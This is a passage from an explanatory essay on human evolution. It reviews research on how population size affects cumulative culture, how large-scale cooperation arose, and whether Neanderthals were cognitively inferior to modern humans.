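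Hunter-gatherers fit the idea less well, and an analysis of their toolkits found no such effect. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, notes that critics have pointed to small populations with highly complex technology, such as the Polar Inuit of Greenland, who used complex implements although only a few hundred people were in regular contact. Kline and Boyd reply that earlier studies with negative results used mainland peoples and lacked data on contact with neighbours, who could have supplied missing skills. That is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a critic must now show that a small group with complex tools had no one to learn from. The Polar Inuit reportedly lost the skill of building kayaks and later regained it, which suggests that small groups can hold complex skills but may need outside help to keep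 them.

Walker, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, looked for a threshold. They treated rock art like an infection that dies out if communities meet too rarely to pass it on. They compared 119 dated sites with estimates of ancient population density, and estimated the threshold at about 12 people per 100 square kilometres. Only 5% of the sites were in areas below that density, compared with more than 40% of places and periods without recorded rock art. A model with a threshold fitted better than one in which rock art increased in proportion to population. Outside Australia and south-western Europe, however, the two models fitted about equally well, and archaeologists have barely searched many other regions.

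None of these comparisons shows which came first, since in Kremer's loop better tools also feed more people.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the size of each group. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave groups of different sizes a simple technology and a complex one that took more steps to produce. The larger groups maintained greater complexity. This supports the part of Henrich's model about loss. However, *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that such experiments test whether groups can maintain a technology, and provide little evidence about how technologies become more complex.

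Another experiment had the opposite result. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes chains of people who folded paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. People who saw more planes had better ones to choose from, yet flight distances improved over the generations only when each person saw a single plane. Even then, the improvement was about the same as when people practised alone. The extra planes may have overloaded people's memory, so they copied none of them well. An apprentice with years to watch several experts would have less trouble, but the experiment shows that better examples don't help unless learners can take in what they see.

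### Who copies whom

Much of the theoretical dispute is about Henrich's assumption that every learner finds and copies the most skilled person. He defends the assumption as cautious because, if skills decay even when learners choose perfectly, they will surely decay when learners choose badly.

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, first tested a different assumption, the Gumbel distribution. Its long tail makes large populations look especially valuable, because their best members are so exceptional. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 raises the best person's expected lead over the average by about 1.8 standard deviations in a Gumbel distribution, but by only about 0.6 in a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Vaesen found that a shrinking population still loses skills under the normal distribution, though it has to shrink more to lose the same amount,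 so Henrich's explanation of Tasmania largely holds under that distribution too.

The rule for choosing whom to copy matters more. Powell and colleagues had adapted Henrich's model to explain why art and new kinds of tools became common late in the last ice age. In their version, children learn from a parent and may then learn from a more skilled adult, and they are more likely to choose adults with a bigger lead in skill. When Vaesen made children choose the second teacher at random, or favour people with ordinary skills, population size no longer had an effect. A larger population is more likely to include an exceptional net-maker, but this helps only if learners seek that person out.

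Assuming perfect copying therefore makes gains easier to explain, though it makes losses harder to explain. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the assumption for losses too. If people copy whatever is most common, skill does not depend on population size, so a fall in population can't have caused the loss. They cite field studies in which people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents, and later from a mixture of relatives, experts and others. Henrich had already found that learning from parents slows change without altering the critical number, as long as people copy the best person some of the time. That answers part of the objection, but we don't know how often people in prehistoric societies learned from the best person.

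Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a population would let a useful skill decay. They imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets. Disease then kills some of its members, and the less skilled survivors catch only 90. The survivors might practise more, trade with neighbours or be content with 90 fish, since they have fewer people to feed. Henrich's model leaves out these responses. They seem more plausible over a few years than over the thousands of years of Tasmanian isolation, though, because a group that practises harder still has to pass the skill on.

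Henrich and other supporters replied that the critics had overlooked findings that link population size to rates of innovation and to the complexity of languages. Those findings make it more plausible that population size matters in general, but they can't show that it caused the changes in Tasmania or ice-age Europe.

### What makes a skill complex

Henrich treats a skill as complex when it is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead uses the economist Herbert Simon's definition, in which a technology is complex when its parts depend heavily on one another. For instance, a longer arrow may fly badly unless the maker also changes the feathers and the bow.

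In their model, a skill is a string of elements, each in one of two states, and the skill's quality is the average of the elements' values. In one example with three elements, a copying error raises the third element's value from 0.3 to 0.6. If the elements are independent, the skill improves. But if the first element's value depends on the third element, the same error can also lower the first element's value from 0.7 to 0.3, which makes the skill worse.

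Querbes and colleagues simulated populations of 10 and 500 for 100 generations. The larger population did better when the elements were mostly independent and errors were rare. With many elements and connections, it still contained better individuals, but it no longer had a consistent advantage in building on earlier progress. Good performers stood out less, so learners often chose worse ones. The knowledge was also unstable. If a method has 50 steps and learners get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 39% of copies contain at least one error. In a tightly connected method, one error can spoil much of the rest.

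This is a serious limit on Henrich's result, because many important technologies have parts that must fit together. However, people can often see that a boat leaks and repair it before anyone copies it, whereas the learners in this model copy first and keep whatever results.

### The collective brain

Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a population whose members learn from one another a collective brain because, in their view, inventions come from the whole network, much as a thought comes from many neurons. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) that a collective brain's rate of innovation depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they pass on information and how different their ideas are. Increasing any of these can also do harm. For example, highly accurate copying can leave everyone with the same ideas.

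Contact between groups matters because people can combine inventions from different places. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, simulated populations in which major inventions lead to related tools and can combine with other major inventions. A single population of 50 ended up with about 40,000 tools, while the same 50 people in two isolated halves had about 8,000. Occasional migration between the halves caused a burst of new combinations that gradually faded, and frequent migration kept the number of tools permanently higher. The size of these effects depends on the assumption that every combination is useful, which is far too optimistic. The direction is more believable, and it means that population size can be very misleading if we ignore how much contact people have with each other.

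More contact between people can also make a society lose rare skills. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019) models people who learn a skill more easily when several of their contacts have it. If there are 100 skills and each person has one at random, the chance that at least two of six contacts share a skill is 14%. With 20 contacts, it is 87%. People with many contacts therefore keep meeting the same skills, become very good at them and lose the rare ones. Sparse networks preserve more skills but produce fewer experts. Which kind of network is better depends on whether a society needs excellence at a few things or competence at many.

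The way people choose teachers has a similar effect. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* reports that when many people learn from the same person, a population can behave like a much smaller one. The same tends to happen in networks where a few people have most of the connections. Networks of tight clusters joined by a few long-distance links tend to behave like larger populations. Henrich's rule that everyone copies the best person spreads excellent technique quickly, but in a real society it would also eliminate the variety that later inventors might need.

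### Four centuries of Go

The board game Go offers an unusually long record of how a community's ideas change as it grows. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, nearly all played by professionals or other strong players. These moves shape much of the rest of the game. Players used 256 different pairs, but eight accounted for 90% of games, so the variety was equivalent to about 11 equally popular pairs.

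In the decades after the Second World War, the variety of openings rose with the number of players until the early 1980s. It then fell as the number of players about doubled, and the periods with the most players had the least variety on record. Over the same decades, the players went from many small communities to a few very large ones. Beheim thinks that strong connections let players settle on standard openings too quickly, as in the models of dense networks.

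Players may have dropped some openings because they had learned that they were bad, so low variety does not mean that knowledge was lost. Some recent Go programs taught themselves without studying human games and became far stronger than any person, yet they settled on openings much like the ones that professionals already favoured. This suggests that the large, connected community had found good moves and had not merely copied a fashion. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human openings changed quickly for a short time, but no new families of openings appeared. The games can't show what players might have discovered if they had stayed in smaller groups.

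The benefits of a large population also depend on how people divide their knowledge. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compare the only doctor in a small town, who must know some of everything, with a New York specialist who treats one part of the kidney. Specialists collectively know more, but a society needs many kinds of them, and people with different training find it harder to work together. In their account, growing societies respond by forming smaller units, such as firms, departments and regional governments. A collective brain of millions therefore needs people who will share knowledge with strangers and rely on work they can't check.

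## The view that large-scale cooperation made humans dominant

Few other animals cooperate in large groups or with strangers. Chimpanzees hunt and patrol with companions they have known for years, and they sometimes kill strangers who enter their territory. Some researchers therefore think humans became dominant because they could act together, first in small bands and later in states of millions. If they are right, one person was never much more formidable than one ape, and brains and tools mattered mostly because many people could agree on how to use them.

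### Joint goals

The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces the difference to early childhood. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) argues that what sets humans apart is shared intentionality, the ability to act with others on joint goals and intentions. Two people carrying a table share a goal, because each knows that both want to move it and each adjusts to the other. Two people running for the same bus want the same thing but don't share a goal. Shared intentionality also involves joint attention, in which two people look at something and each knows that the other is looking too.

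Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue in *The Gap is Social* that humans evolved both skills for treating other people as partners and an unusual wish to share experiences with them. Both appear at around one year of age.

In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello compared children aged 18 to 24 months with three young human-raised chimpanzees. Each child or chimpanzee did four activities with an adult human. Two were problems with a prize, such as a box that one partner had to hold open while the other reached in. The other two were games with no prize, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline. Partway through each activity, the adult stopped. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, and some children put the prize back so that they could repeat the task. The chimpanzees showed no interest in the games, and none of them ever tried to get the adult to start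 again.

Three chimpanzees is a very small sample, and their partner belonged to another species. The primatologist Christophe Boesch, who watched wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys in Ivory Coast, objects that chimpanzees do take different roles, with some driving the prey and others blocking its escape. Tomasello replies that each chimpanzee may just be taking the best position still open. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by watching, since both would put the same animals in the same trees. Even if Boesch is right, these hunts involve only a few animals that know each other well.

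### Cooperation among strangers

Shared intentionality helps to explain small-scale cooperation, such as two people carrying a table, but not how a country raises an army. In *Why humans run the world*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2015) thinks that numbers and flexibility matter only in combination. Bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, and cannot reorganize the hive when conditions change. Wolves and chimpanzees cooperate more flexibly, but only with individuals they know. If he and a chimpanzee were stranded on an island, Harari would bet on the chimpanzee, but he expects 1,000 humans to beat 1,000 chimpanzees easily.

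Yuval Noah Harari credits large-scale human cooperation to shared stories, among which he counts gods, nations, human rights and money. A stranger will trade bananas for a dollar bill, which has little practical use, because both people believe it has value.

In the thought experiment of a contest between thousands, the humans start with a common language and some idea of what a leader or a rota is, as well as a talent for cooperation. A thousand people with no common language would do much worse. Shared belief also leaves much of this cooperation unexplained. Many patriots evade their taxes, and the banana seller depends on police who arrest forgers as well as on faith in the dollar. People who share a story know what to expect of each other, but they still need some reason to keep their side of the bargain when they could gain by cheating.

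### How cooperation outgrows the family

Evolution can explain why relatives help each other. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that genes for helping spread when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the share of genes the two have in common by descent, exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings share half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. First cousins share an eighth, so it must be more than eight times the loss. Kinship provides almost no evolutionary reason to help strangers.

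Suppose that ten unrelated villagers dig an irrigation ditch, and each day of digging eventually produces three days' worth of food, which they share equally. If everyone digs, each villager gets three days' worth of food for each day of work. But a villager's own day of digging adds only 0.3 of a day's food to their share, so each would do better by staying home while the others dig. With 100 villagers, it adds only 0.03 of a day's food.

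Reputation can solve this if people refuse to help known shirkers. According to the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, reputation can sustain helping only if the chance of knowing someone's record exceeds what the helper gives up divided by what the recipient gains. If the helper gives up one unit and the recipient gains five, people need to know each other's records more than a fifth of the time. That is easy in a village of 150, which has 11,175 pairs of people, but harder in a town of 10,000, which has almost 50 million.

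Punishment works even when people have short memories. If the villagers fine anyone who stays at home a day's food, a shirker loses more than the 0.7 they save. In experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players gave more to a common fund when they could pay to fine free riders. Without fines, contributions fell over time. But fining people takes effort, and everyone would prefer someone else to do it. Shared norms reduce this problem, because people who feel ashamed of shirking rarely need a fine. Large societies also pay judges and police to do the punishing. Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026), in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, propose that institutional rules replace personal knowledge in this way. Their model predicts that complexity grows with the sixth root of population, so a society with ten times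 the people should be about 1.5 times as complex, and data on hundreds of societies support this.

None of this explains why groups end up with norms that help everyone rather than useless or harmful ones. One possible explanation is competition between groups. In a simple example, two villages have 100 people each, with 80 cooperators in the first and 20 in the second. Each person leaves one successor, plus a bonus equal to the share of cooperators in their village, but cooperators leave 0.1 fewer because helping others takes effort. In the next generation, cooperators fall from 80% to 79% of the first village and from 20% to 19% of the second. But the first village grows to 172 people and the second to 118, so cooperators rise from 50% to 54% of the combined population.

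The gain lasts only if villages stay different from each other. Culture helps because newcomers tend to adopt local habits and a defeated village may copy the winner's rules. In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin calls this process cultural multilevel selection and argues that competition between societies pushed them to cooperate on an ever larger scale.

### Ibn Khaldun and the frontier

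In 1377 the North African historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history around the idea that cohesive groups beat richer ones. He called group solidarity *asabiyya*, and thought it was strongest among desert peoples, who depended on one another to survive. In his account, such a group could conquer a wealthy city whose inhabitants had left their defence to hired soldiers. The new rulers then grew used to luxury and came to distrust their old companions, and within about three generations another hardy group replaced them. The Mongol and Manchu conquests of China, each by a people far less numerous than the Chinese, seem to fit this pattern.

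Turchin places the source of cohesion at the frontier rather than in the desert. He argues that people become most cohesive where they face very different and hostile neighbours, and lose that cohesion in the safe centre of a large empire. In the model in his *Historical Dynamics* (2003), cohesion grows fastest at the frontier, grows more slowly further inside, and shrinks beyond a distance b. For an empire that extends a distance A from its frontier, the average growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/(2b). If b is 200 kilometres, an empire 300 kilometres deep is still becoming more cohesive, while one 500 kilometres deep is losing cohesion. An empire that expands far enough therefore loses the cohesion that helped it expand, as in Ibn Khaldun's account.

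It is hard to know how much solidarity a group had. If historians judge it by whether the group won, they can't also use it to explain the victory. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) cites a similar worry that researchers may be unable to measure the key variables in Turchin's field consistently.

### What made societies larger

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, avoided the problem by testing causes that leave more evidence. They used data from Seshat, a databank of past societies, on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and 1900. They measured social scale (population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in the hierarchy, and how specialised government was, judged by 11 features such as full-time judges and professional soldiers.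 They tried to predict these three outcomes in each century from their earlier values and from 17 possible causes a century before. They compared over 100,000 combinations, scoring each on accuracy with a penalty for extra causes.

| Type of cause | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yields; time since farming began | Supported |
| War between societies | Iron and cavalry; variety of weapons and defences | Supported, with iron and cavalry strongest |
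| Services and trade | Irrigation, roads, markets, money | Not supported |
| Size itself | Population, territory | Not supported |
| Conflict within societies | Social classes, chains of command | Not supported |
| Religion | Gods who punish wrongdoing; human sacrifice | Not supported |

The equation for social scale shows how large the effects are:

scale a century later = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

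Scale is logarithmic, so 5 corresponds to about 100,000 people and 6 to a million. Iron and cavalry together score 2. In a society with yields of one tonne per hectare and 3,000 years of farming, but no iron or cavalry, scale settles at about 4.6, or some 36,000 people. When both arrive, scale rises by 0.32 in the first century, which roughly doubles the population, and eventually settles at 6. About two thirds of the total rise happens in the first four centuries. These figures are rough because the published coefficients are rounded, but the delay resembles the historical one. Very large empires arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached each main region of Eurasia.

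Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. In 23% of the regions where it was common by 500 BC, no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres had formed by AD 1500. *Rise of the war machines* found that military technology depended on world population, links between regions, iron and horses, but hardly at all on a state's size or government. For example, stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas were the first to fight on horseback.

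This is good evidence that war helped to create large states, but weaker evidence about cooperation. Turchin and colleagues did not measure trust or solidarity. Horses might enlarge empires by letting rulers move troops and messages further, without making anyone more cooperative. Turchin and colleagues think the Aztec empire stayed small mainly because its armies and supplies travelled on foot. A large state may also hold together partly through fear. The test's outcome was the size and complexity of human societies, so it can't show why humans dominate other animals.

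The Inca empire is an awkward case because it became enormous without cavalry. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Incas had llamas to carry loads. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, the historian Scheidel (2026), who is sympathetic to this kind of research, replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire.

### The dispute over Seshat

Seshat's reputation suffered after an earlier study, in which Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) used it to argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had grown to around a million people. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 490 of the 801 observations of such beliefs were missing, and that the study had counted every missing value as an absence. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known values or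 filled the gaps with standard methods, the beliefs appeared before societies reached that size. The journal *Nature* published the criticism, and the study was withdrawn the same year.

Other critics objected to how the data were collected. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland and other specialists questioned how far expert historians had been involved. Slingerland also complained that research assistants had copied one observation into the records of many later societies. The Seshat team answered in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* that the critics had misunderstood or misrepresented its methods. In *They call it coding errors*, Turchin added that Slingerland runs a rival database. He also defended a disputed entry about China, arguing that thousands of inscribed bones from the late Shang dynasty describe a high god who sends storms and ruins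 harvests, but don't suggest that this god cared how people behaved. Turchin gives more evidence about that entry than his critics do, but it doesn't address the problem with how the team handled missing values.

The critics had mostly examined the religious data, so their findings don't carry over directly to iron and horses. The 2022 study also used a standard statistical method to fill many of the gaps in its data. But its measure of weapons and defences, which combines 46 items, still scores an item as absent when there is no evidence that a society used it. Turchin and colleagues defend this rule because they wanted to know which weapons people actually used. But small, early societies leave less evidence, so the rule could make them look less well armed than they were and exaggerate the link between weapons and size. The result for iron and cavalry is safer because it uses separate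 data on when each spread. The negative result for religion is less certain, because errors in measuring a cause often make it look unimportant.

### Ants and termites

Social insects come closest to testing what numbers and coordination can achieve without much individual intelligence. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the insects, mites and similar animals in the world's soil have a dry mass of about 200 million tonnes. Termites make up about 80 million tonnes of that and ants about 20 million. People and their livestock have a dry mass of about 300 million tonnes. The totals could be wrong by a factor of two.

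Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. They gathered most of the published figures for ants living in leaf litter, which came from over 26,800 square metres of litter, and scaled them up by habitat (Fayle and Klimes 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*).

Ants also cooperate with strangers. Argentine ants from nests thousands of kilometres apart in southern Europe treat each other as nestmates because they recognise a shared chemical label. Cooperation with strangers is therefore not uniquely human, and Harari's argument depends on the flexibility of human cooperation. Insect colonies have some flexibility too. Honeybee scouts compare possible nest sites before a swarm moves, and ant colonies switch workers between tasks as conditions change. But these colonies choose only among responses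 that have already evolved.

An insect colony can't adopt a new way of life within a generation. Some ants have farmed fungus for tens of millions of years, and their methods have changed about as slowly as their bodies. An individual bumblebee can learn to solve a two-step puzzle from a trained companion, but its colony lasts only one season and has little chance to build on what its members discover. People in Hawaii, by contrast, first met Europeans in 1778, and within about thirty years the ruler Kamehameha had acquired Western weapons and used them to unite the islands.

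Ants greatly affect the soil and other small animals, and some species drive out their rivals. But ants have never had the kind of control over people that people have over ants when they decide whether to turn a forest into a car park. The comparison is imperfect because ants are also tiny and can't use fire. Even so, it is hard to believe that larger ants with the same fixed habits would have gained that kind of control.

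### Whether cooperation is a separate cause

When species are compared, cooperation looks like part of the cognitive advantage rather than an alternative to it, because understanding a partner's goal and following rules about what strangers owe each other are both mental skills. Tomasello's view differs from the simplest intelligence view because it also requires a motive. A highly intelligent animal with no interest in joint projects would not join others in digging a ditch. Cooperation may also have shaped the evolution of these mental skills. Planer's *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality* examines a model in which raising children and foraging together favoured the skills for sharing goals. If that model is right, some cooperation existed before the skills that now make much more of it possible.

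Large-scale cooperation also depends on accumulated knowledge. Courts, ranks and tax records are inventions that people have to learn, like nets or kayaks. In Turchin and colleagues' data, the most common gap between the start of farming and the first large state was about 2,000 years, which suggests that people needed a long time to work out the necessary institutions. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that many societies shrank because they did not develop new institutions to control larger areas or cope with changed conditions.

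The earliest human dominance, however, came long before states and courts. Hunters in bands of a few dozen could kill animals far larger than themselves. They had to plan together and share the meat, but they didn't have to cooperate with millions of strangers, so Harari's explanation fits the past 10,000 years much better than the period before.

The case for treating cooperation as a separate cause is strongest when human societies compete with each other. Both sides have much the same inborn ability and may have similar tools, but one may keep its allies while the other splits into factions. Ibn Khaldun observed that solidarity can rise or collapse within a few generations, which is too fast for inborn ability to change and often too fast for a society to lose its knowledge.

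## Whether Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans

The Neanderthals offer the closest thing to a test of how much a cognitive advantage matters, because wars between present-day societies can't show this. They lived from about 350,000 to 40,000 years ago, from Portugal to the Altai Mountains of Central Asia and as far south as Israel. They disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. One widely used estimate is that the two lineages split 550,000 to 765,000 years ago, which left plenty of time for their minds to diverge. They could still have children together, though, and about 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa is Neanderthal.

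If individual intelligence explains why modern humans replaced Neanderthals, Neanderthals should have been less intelligent. Their disappearance alone doesn't show that they were. Villa and Roebroeks (2014) point out in *Neandertal Demise* that farmers from the Near East later displaced Europe's hunter-gatherers, who were not cognitively inferior. Researchers therefore look for evidence of a cognitive difference in Neanderthal skull shape, ancient DNA and the objects Neanderthals made.

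### Fitting a brain inside a skull

Brains don't fossilise, but the inside of a skull preserves their size and outer shape. In *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018) used this to estimate the size of separate brain regions in four Neanderthals and four early modern humans. They scanned the fossil skulls, made an average brain from MRI scans of 1,185 living people, and used a computer to stretch that brain to fit each skull. The same procedure can turn a scan of a chimpanzee's brain into a good approximation of a bonobo's.

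Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the groups. The Neanderthals did have a smaller cerebellum relative to the cerebrum, the large folded part of the brain above it. The ratio averaged 0.127 in Neanderthals, 0.135 in early modern humans and 0.136 in living people. Dividing the published volumes gives a ratio for each skull:

| Skull | Group | Cerebrum (cc) | Cerebellum (cc) | Ratio |
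|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 | Neanderthal | 1,304 | 182 | 0.140 |
| Skhul 5 | Early modern | 1,053 | 146 | 0.139 |
| Mladeč 1 | Early modern | 1,205 | 165 | 0.137 |
| Qafzeh 9 | Early modern | 1,075 | 147 | 0.137 |
| La Ferrassie 1 | Neanderthal | 1,268 | 166 | 0.131 |
| Cro-Magnon 1 | Early modern | 1,208 | 156 | 0.129 |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Neanderthal | 1,159 | 140 | 0.121 |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 | Neanderthal | 912 | 106 | 0.116 |

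The highest cerebellar ratio belongs to a Neanderthal. Without the Forbes' Quarry skull, which has no date, the gap between the two fossil groups would shrink from 0.008 to about 0.005. The Neanderthal cerebellum averaged 149 cc, as large as in living people. Neanderthals had a lower ratio because the rest of their brain was larger.

Kochiyama and colleagues used tests of about 1,100 living people and found that those with a larger cerebellum for their brain size did better at tasks involving attention, flexible thinking, language and memory, but not at tasks that measured speed. They suggest that a smaller cerebellum may have limited Neanderthals' ability to adapt and innovate, and so contributed to their replacement. But the links between cerebellum size and test scores are weak. The strongest, for attention and self-control, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, which accounts for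 less than 2% of the variation in scores.

### Comparing living people

In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of mapping as Kochiyama and colleagues to Americans of European descent and Han Chinese people. In 9 of 13 brain regions, these two living groups differed more than Kochiyama and colleagues' Neanderthals and early modern humans had. Researchers don't generally think differences between living populations matter for evolution. Schoenemann and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts this should not treat similar differences in Neanderthals as important.

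Press reports disagree about how many people took part. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* gives 100 in each group, while GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* gives 200 for the group of European descent. The comparison of living people is fairly reliable with either number. The fossil comparison is less reliable, because chance error is five times as large between two groups of four as between two groups of 100. Such errors usually make two groups look more different than they are, so the true Neanderthal differences may well be smaller than the published ones.

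Schoenemann and colleagues also predicted that the brain differences would produce cognitive gaps of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 points on an IQ scale. With a gap of that size, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outperform a random person from the other group about 54% of the time. A rough calculation shows why the predicted gaps are so small. The Neanderthals' average cerebellum ratio was about 1.6 standard deviations below the early modern average, judged by the spread among living people. Multiplying 1.6 by the correlation of 0.13 gives a gap in attention of about 0.2 standard deviations, close to their result.

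Brain volume is so weakly correlated with how well living people think that almost any difference in volume predicts only a small difference in thinking. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a large mental gap from the volume of Neanderthal brain regions, but it's weak evidence that there was no gap. A chimpanzee's brain is more than six standard deviations smaller than the average human brain. With a correlation of 0.13, the same calculation would put the average chimpanzee less than one standard deviation below the average person. The method clearly fails there, because chimpanzee and human brains differ in much more than size. Neanderthals were far closer to modern humans, but their brains may also have differed in ways that volume doesn't capture.

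### Organisation and growth

Modern humans have round braincases, whereas Neanderthals had long, low ones, and this may reflect a difference in how their brains were organised. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018), the oldest known *Homo sapiens* skulls, from about 300,000 years ago in Morocco, had room for a brain of present-day size but were still elongated. The round shape evolved later and gradually. The institute's researchers think it probably reflects changes in brain organisation, perhaps including how brain areas connect. If so, the brains of our lineage changed without getting larger. Nobody knows whether the change made people better at thinking.

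Neanderthal brains may also have grown more slowly. The anthropology magazine SAPIENS describes a Neanderthal child whose brain had reached 87% of adult size at an age when a modern child's would have reached almost 95%. Slow growth could mean a longer period of learning, or that a larger brain takes longer to build. Evidence from one child isn't enough to tell which is right, or even whether slow growth was typical.

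### What the genes do

DNA can reveal differences that skulls do not show. Two of the best-studied are in the genes TKTL1 and NOVA1, whose proteins each differ by one amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly all living people.

In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put the two versions of TKTL1 into the developing brains of mouse embryos. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that go on to produce neurons, but the Neanderthal version did not. The team also grew organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue made from stem cells, and those with the Neanderthal version had fewer basal radial glia and produced fewer neurons. The change can therefore affect early brain growth, but organoids are very different from an adult brain, and Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. Other researchers replied that a few living people also carry the older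 version, so it doesn't separate all modern humans from Neanderthals.

NOVA1 influences how brain cells edit the instructions from many other genes. In 2021 Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues grew brain organoids with the Neanderthal version and found that they were smaller and rougher, with altered connections between neurons. Critics objected that the gene editing might have deleted one copy of NOVA1 in some cells, which could have produced similar effects. Mice normally have the same version as Neanderthals. In 2025 Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues gave mice the modern human version. Pups then called differently when separated from their mothers, and adult males called differently to females. This makes NOVA1 a reasonable candidate for a role in the evolution of speech. But the change in calls doesn't bring mice closer to having language, and Neanderthals may have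 had other genes that had the same effect.

Both sets of experiments change only one gene. Living people provide a different kind of evidence, because many carry Neanderthal variants in otherwise modern brains. Anthropology.net's *Four missing letters of Neanderthal DNA* (2026) describes a study by Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo of one such variant near DAAM1, a gene involved in brain development. People with two copies have about 1.7 cc less tissue in the occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that handles vision. Zeberg and Pääbo found no link between the variant and intelligence, and any effect on education was at most about 13 fewer days of schooling per copy. A Neanderthal variant can therefore change the size of a brain region without any measurable effect on intelligence. The reduction is also a poor guide to Neanderthals' own brains, since their occipital lobes were larger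 than ours.

The Neanderthal variants that survived in modern humans may be unusually harmless, however. *Effects of introgressed Neanderthal alleles on present-day brain morphology*, a 2026 preprint, suggests that natural selection largely removed the variants behind the main anatomical differences between Neanderthal and modern human brains. This is perhaps the best genetic hint that the differences mattered, but it doesn't show that Neanderthal brains were worse, because a variant that works well alongside other Neanderthal genes may do harm alongside modern human ones.

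Some genetic evidence also suggests that Neanderthals and modern humans were similar. Vessel (2026), in *Modern humans share genomic innovations for complex language with ancient Neanderthals*, reports on research led by Jacob Michaelson that combined the effects of many genetic variants on language. The research suggests that Neanderthals already had some of the genetic basis for complex language, though not necessarily that they spoke as we do.

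### Glue, tools and campsites

Any important difference in how Neanderthal brains worked should show up in what Neanderthals did. The archaeologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge think it does, and argue that Neanderthals had less working memory than modern humans. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as someone does when multiplying 17 by 6 in their head.

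About 70,000 years ago, people in South Africa seem to have made glue for fixing stone points to handles by mixing plant gum, beeswax and powdered ochre, then drying the mixture carefully by a fire. Wynn and Coolidge see such procedures as evidence of modern thinking, including abstract reasoning. On this view, Neanderthals merely used sticky materials that they found.

Villa and Roebroeks reply that Neanderthals were making pitch from birch bark 200,000 years ago. The bark has to be heated to between 340 and 400°C with almost no air, or it burns. At Königsaue in Germany, archaeologists found a lump of this pitch with a fingerprint on one side and the marks of a stone tool and wooden handle. Nobody is sure how Neanderthals made it, and experimenters using simple pits have produced only very small amounts. Neanderthals may have discovered the method by luck and then copied it from each other,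 which would have taken less reasoning than the pitch suggests, but the same is true of the people who made the South African glue.

Villa and Roebroeks reviewed 11 explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, including one based on the glue. Most were based on modern humans being better at something. They compared Neanderthal sites with those of modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, and found that none of the explanations had adequate archaeological support. Neanderthals hunted large animals but also ate birds, rabbits, seafood and plants. They set aside parts of their camps for particular tasks. They used pigments and wore eagle claws before modern humans reached western Eurasia.

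Neanderthals also changed their tools, despite a common claim that they made the same ones for 200,000 years. Several regional styles in Europe each lasted about 30,000 years. Some archaeologists had contrasted these with two inventive periods among modern humans in South Africa, which seemed to last less than 10,000 years each. Newer dates, which are disputed, make those periods much longer, and the style that followed them lasted about 20,000 years.

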